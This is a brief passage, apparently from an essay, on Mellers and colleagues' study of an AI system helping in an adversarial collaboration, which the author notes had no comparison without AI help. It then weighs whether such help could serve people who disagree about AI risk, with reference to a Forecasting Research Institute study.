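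Mellers and colleagues did not compare this with an adversarial collaboration that had no AI help, so the convergence may have come from the experiments alone. They suggest that an AI system can make collaborating easier and the process seem fairer, because neither camp controls the AI. This could help people who disagree about AI risk, provided both sides accept an AI system as impartial on that subject. But the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had no experiment that could settle their dispute, and a better list of their disagreements would not have given them one.
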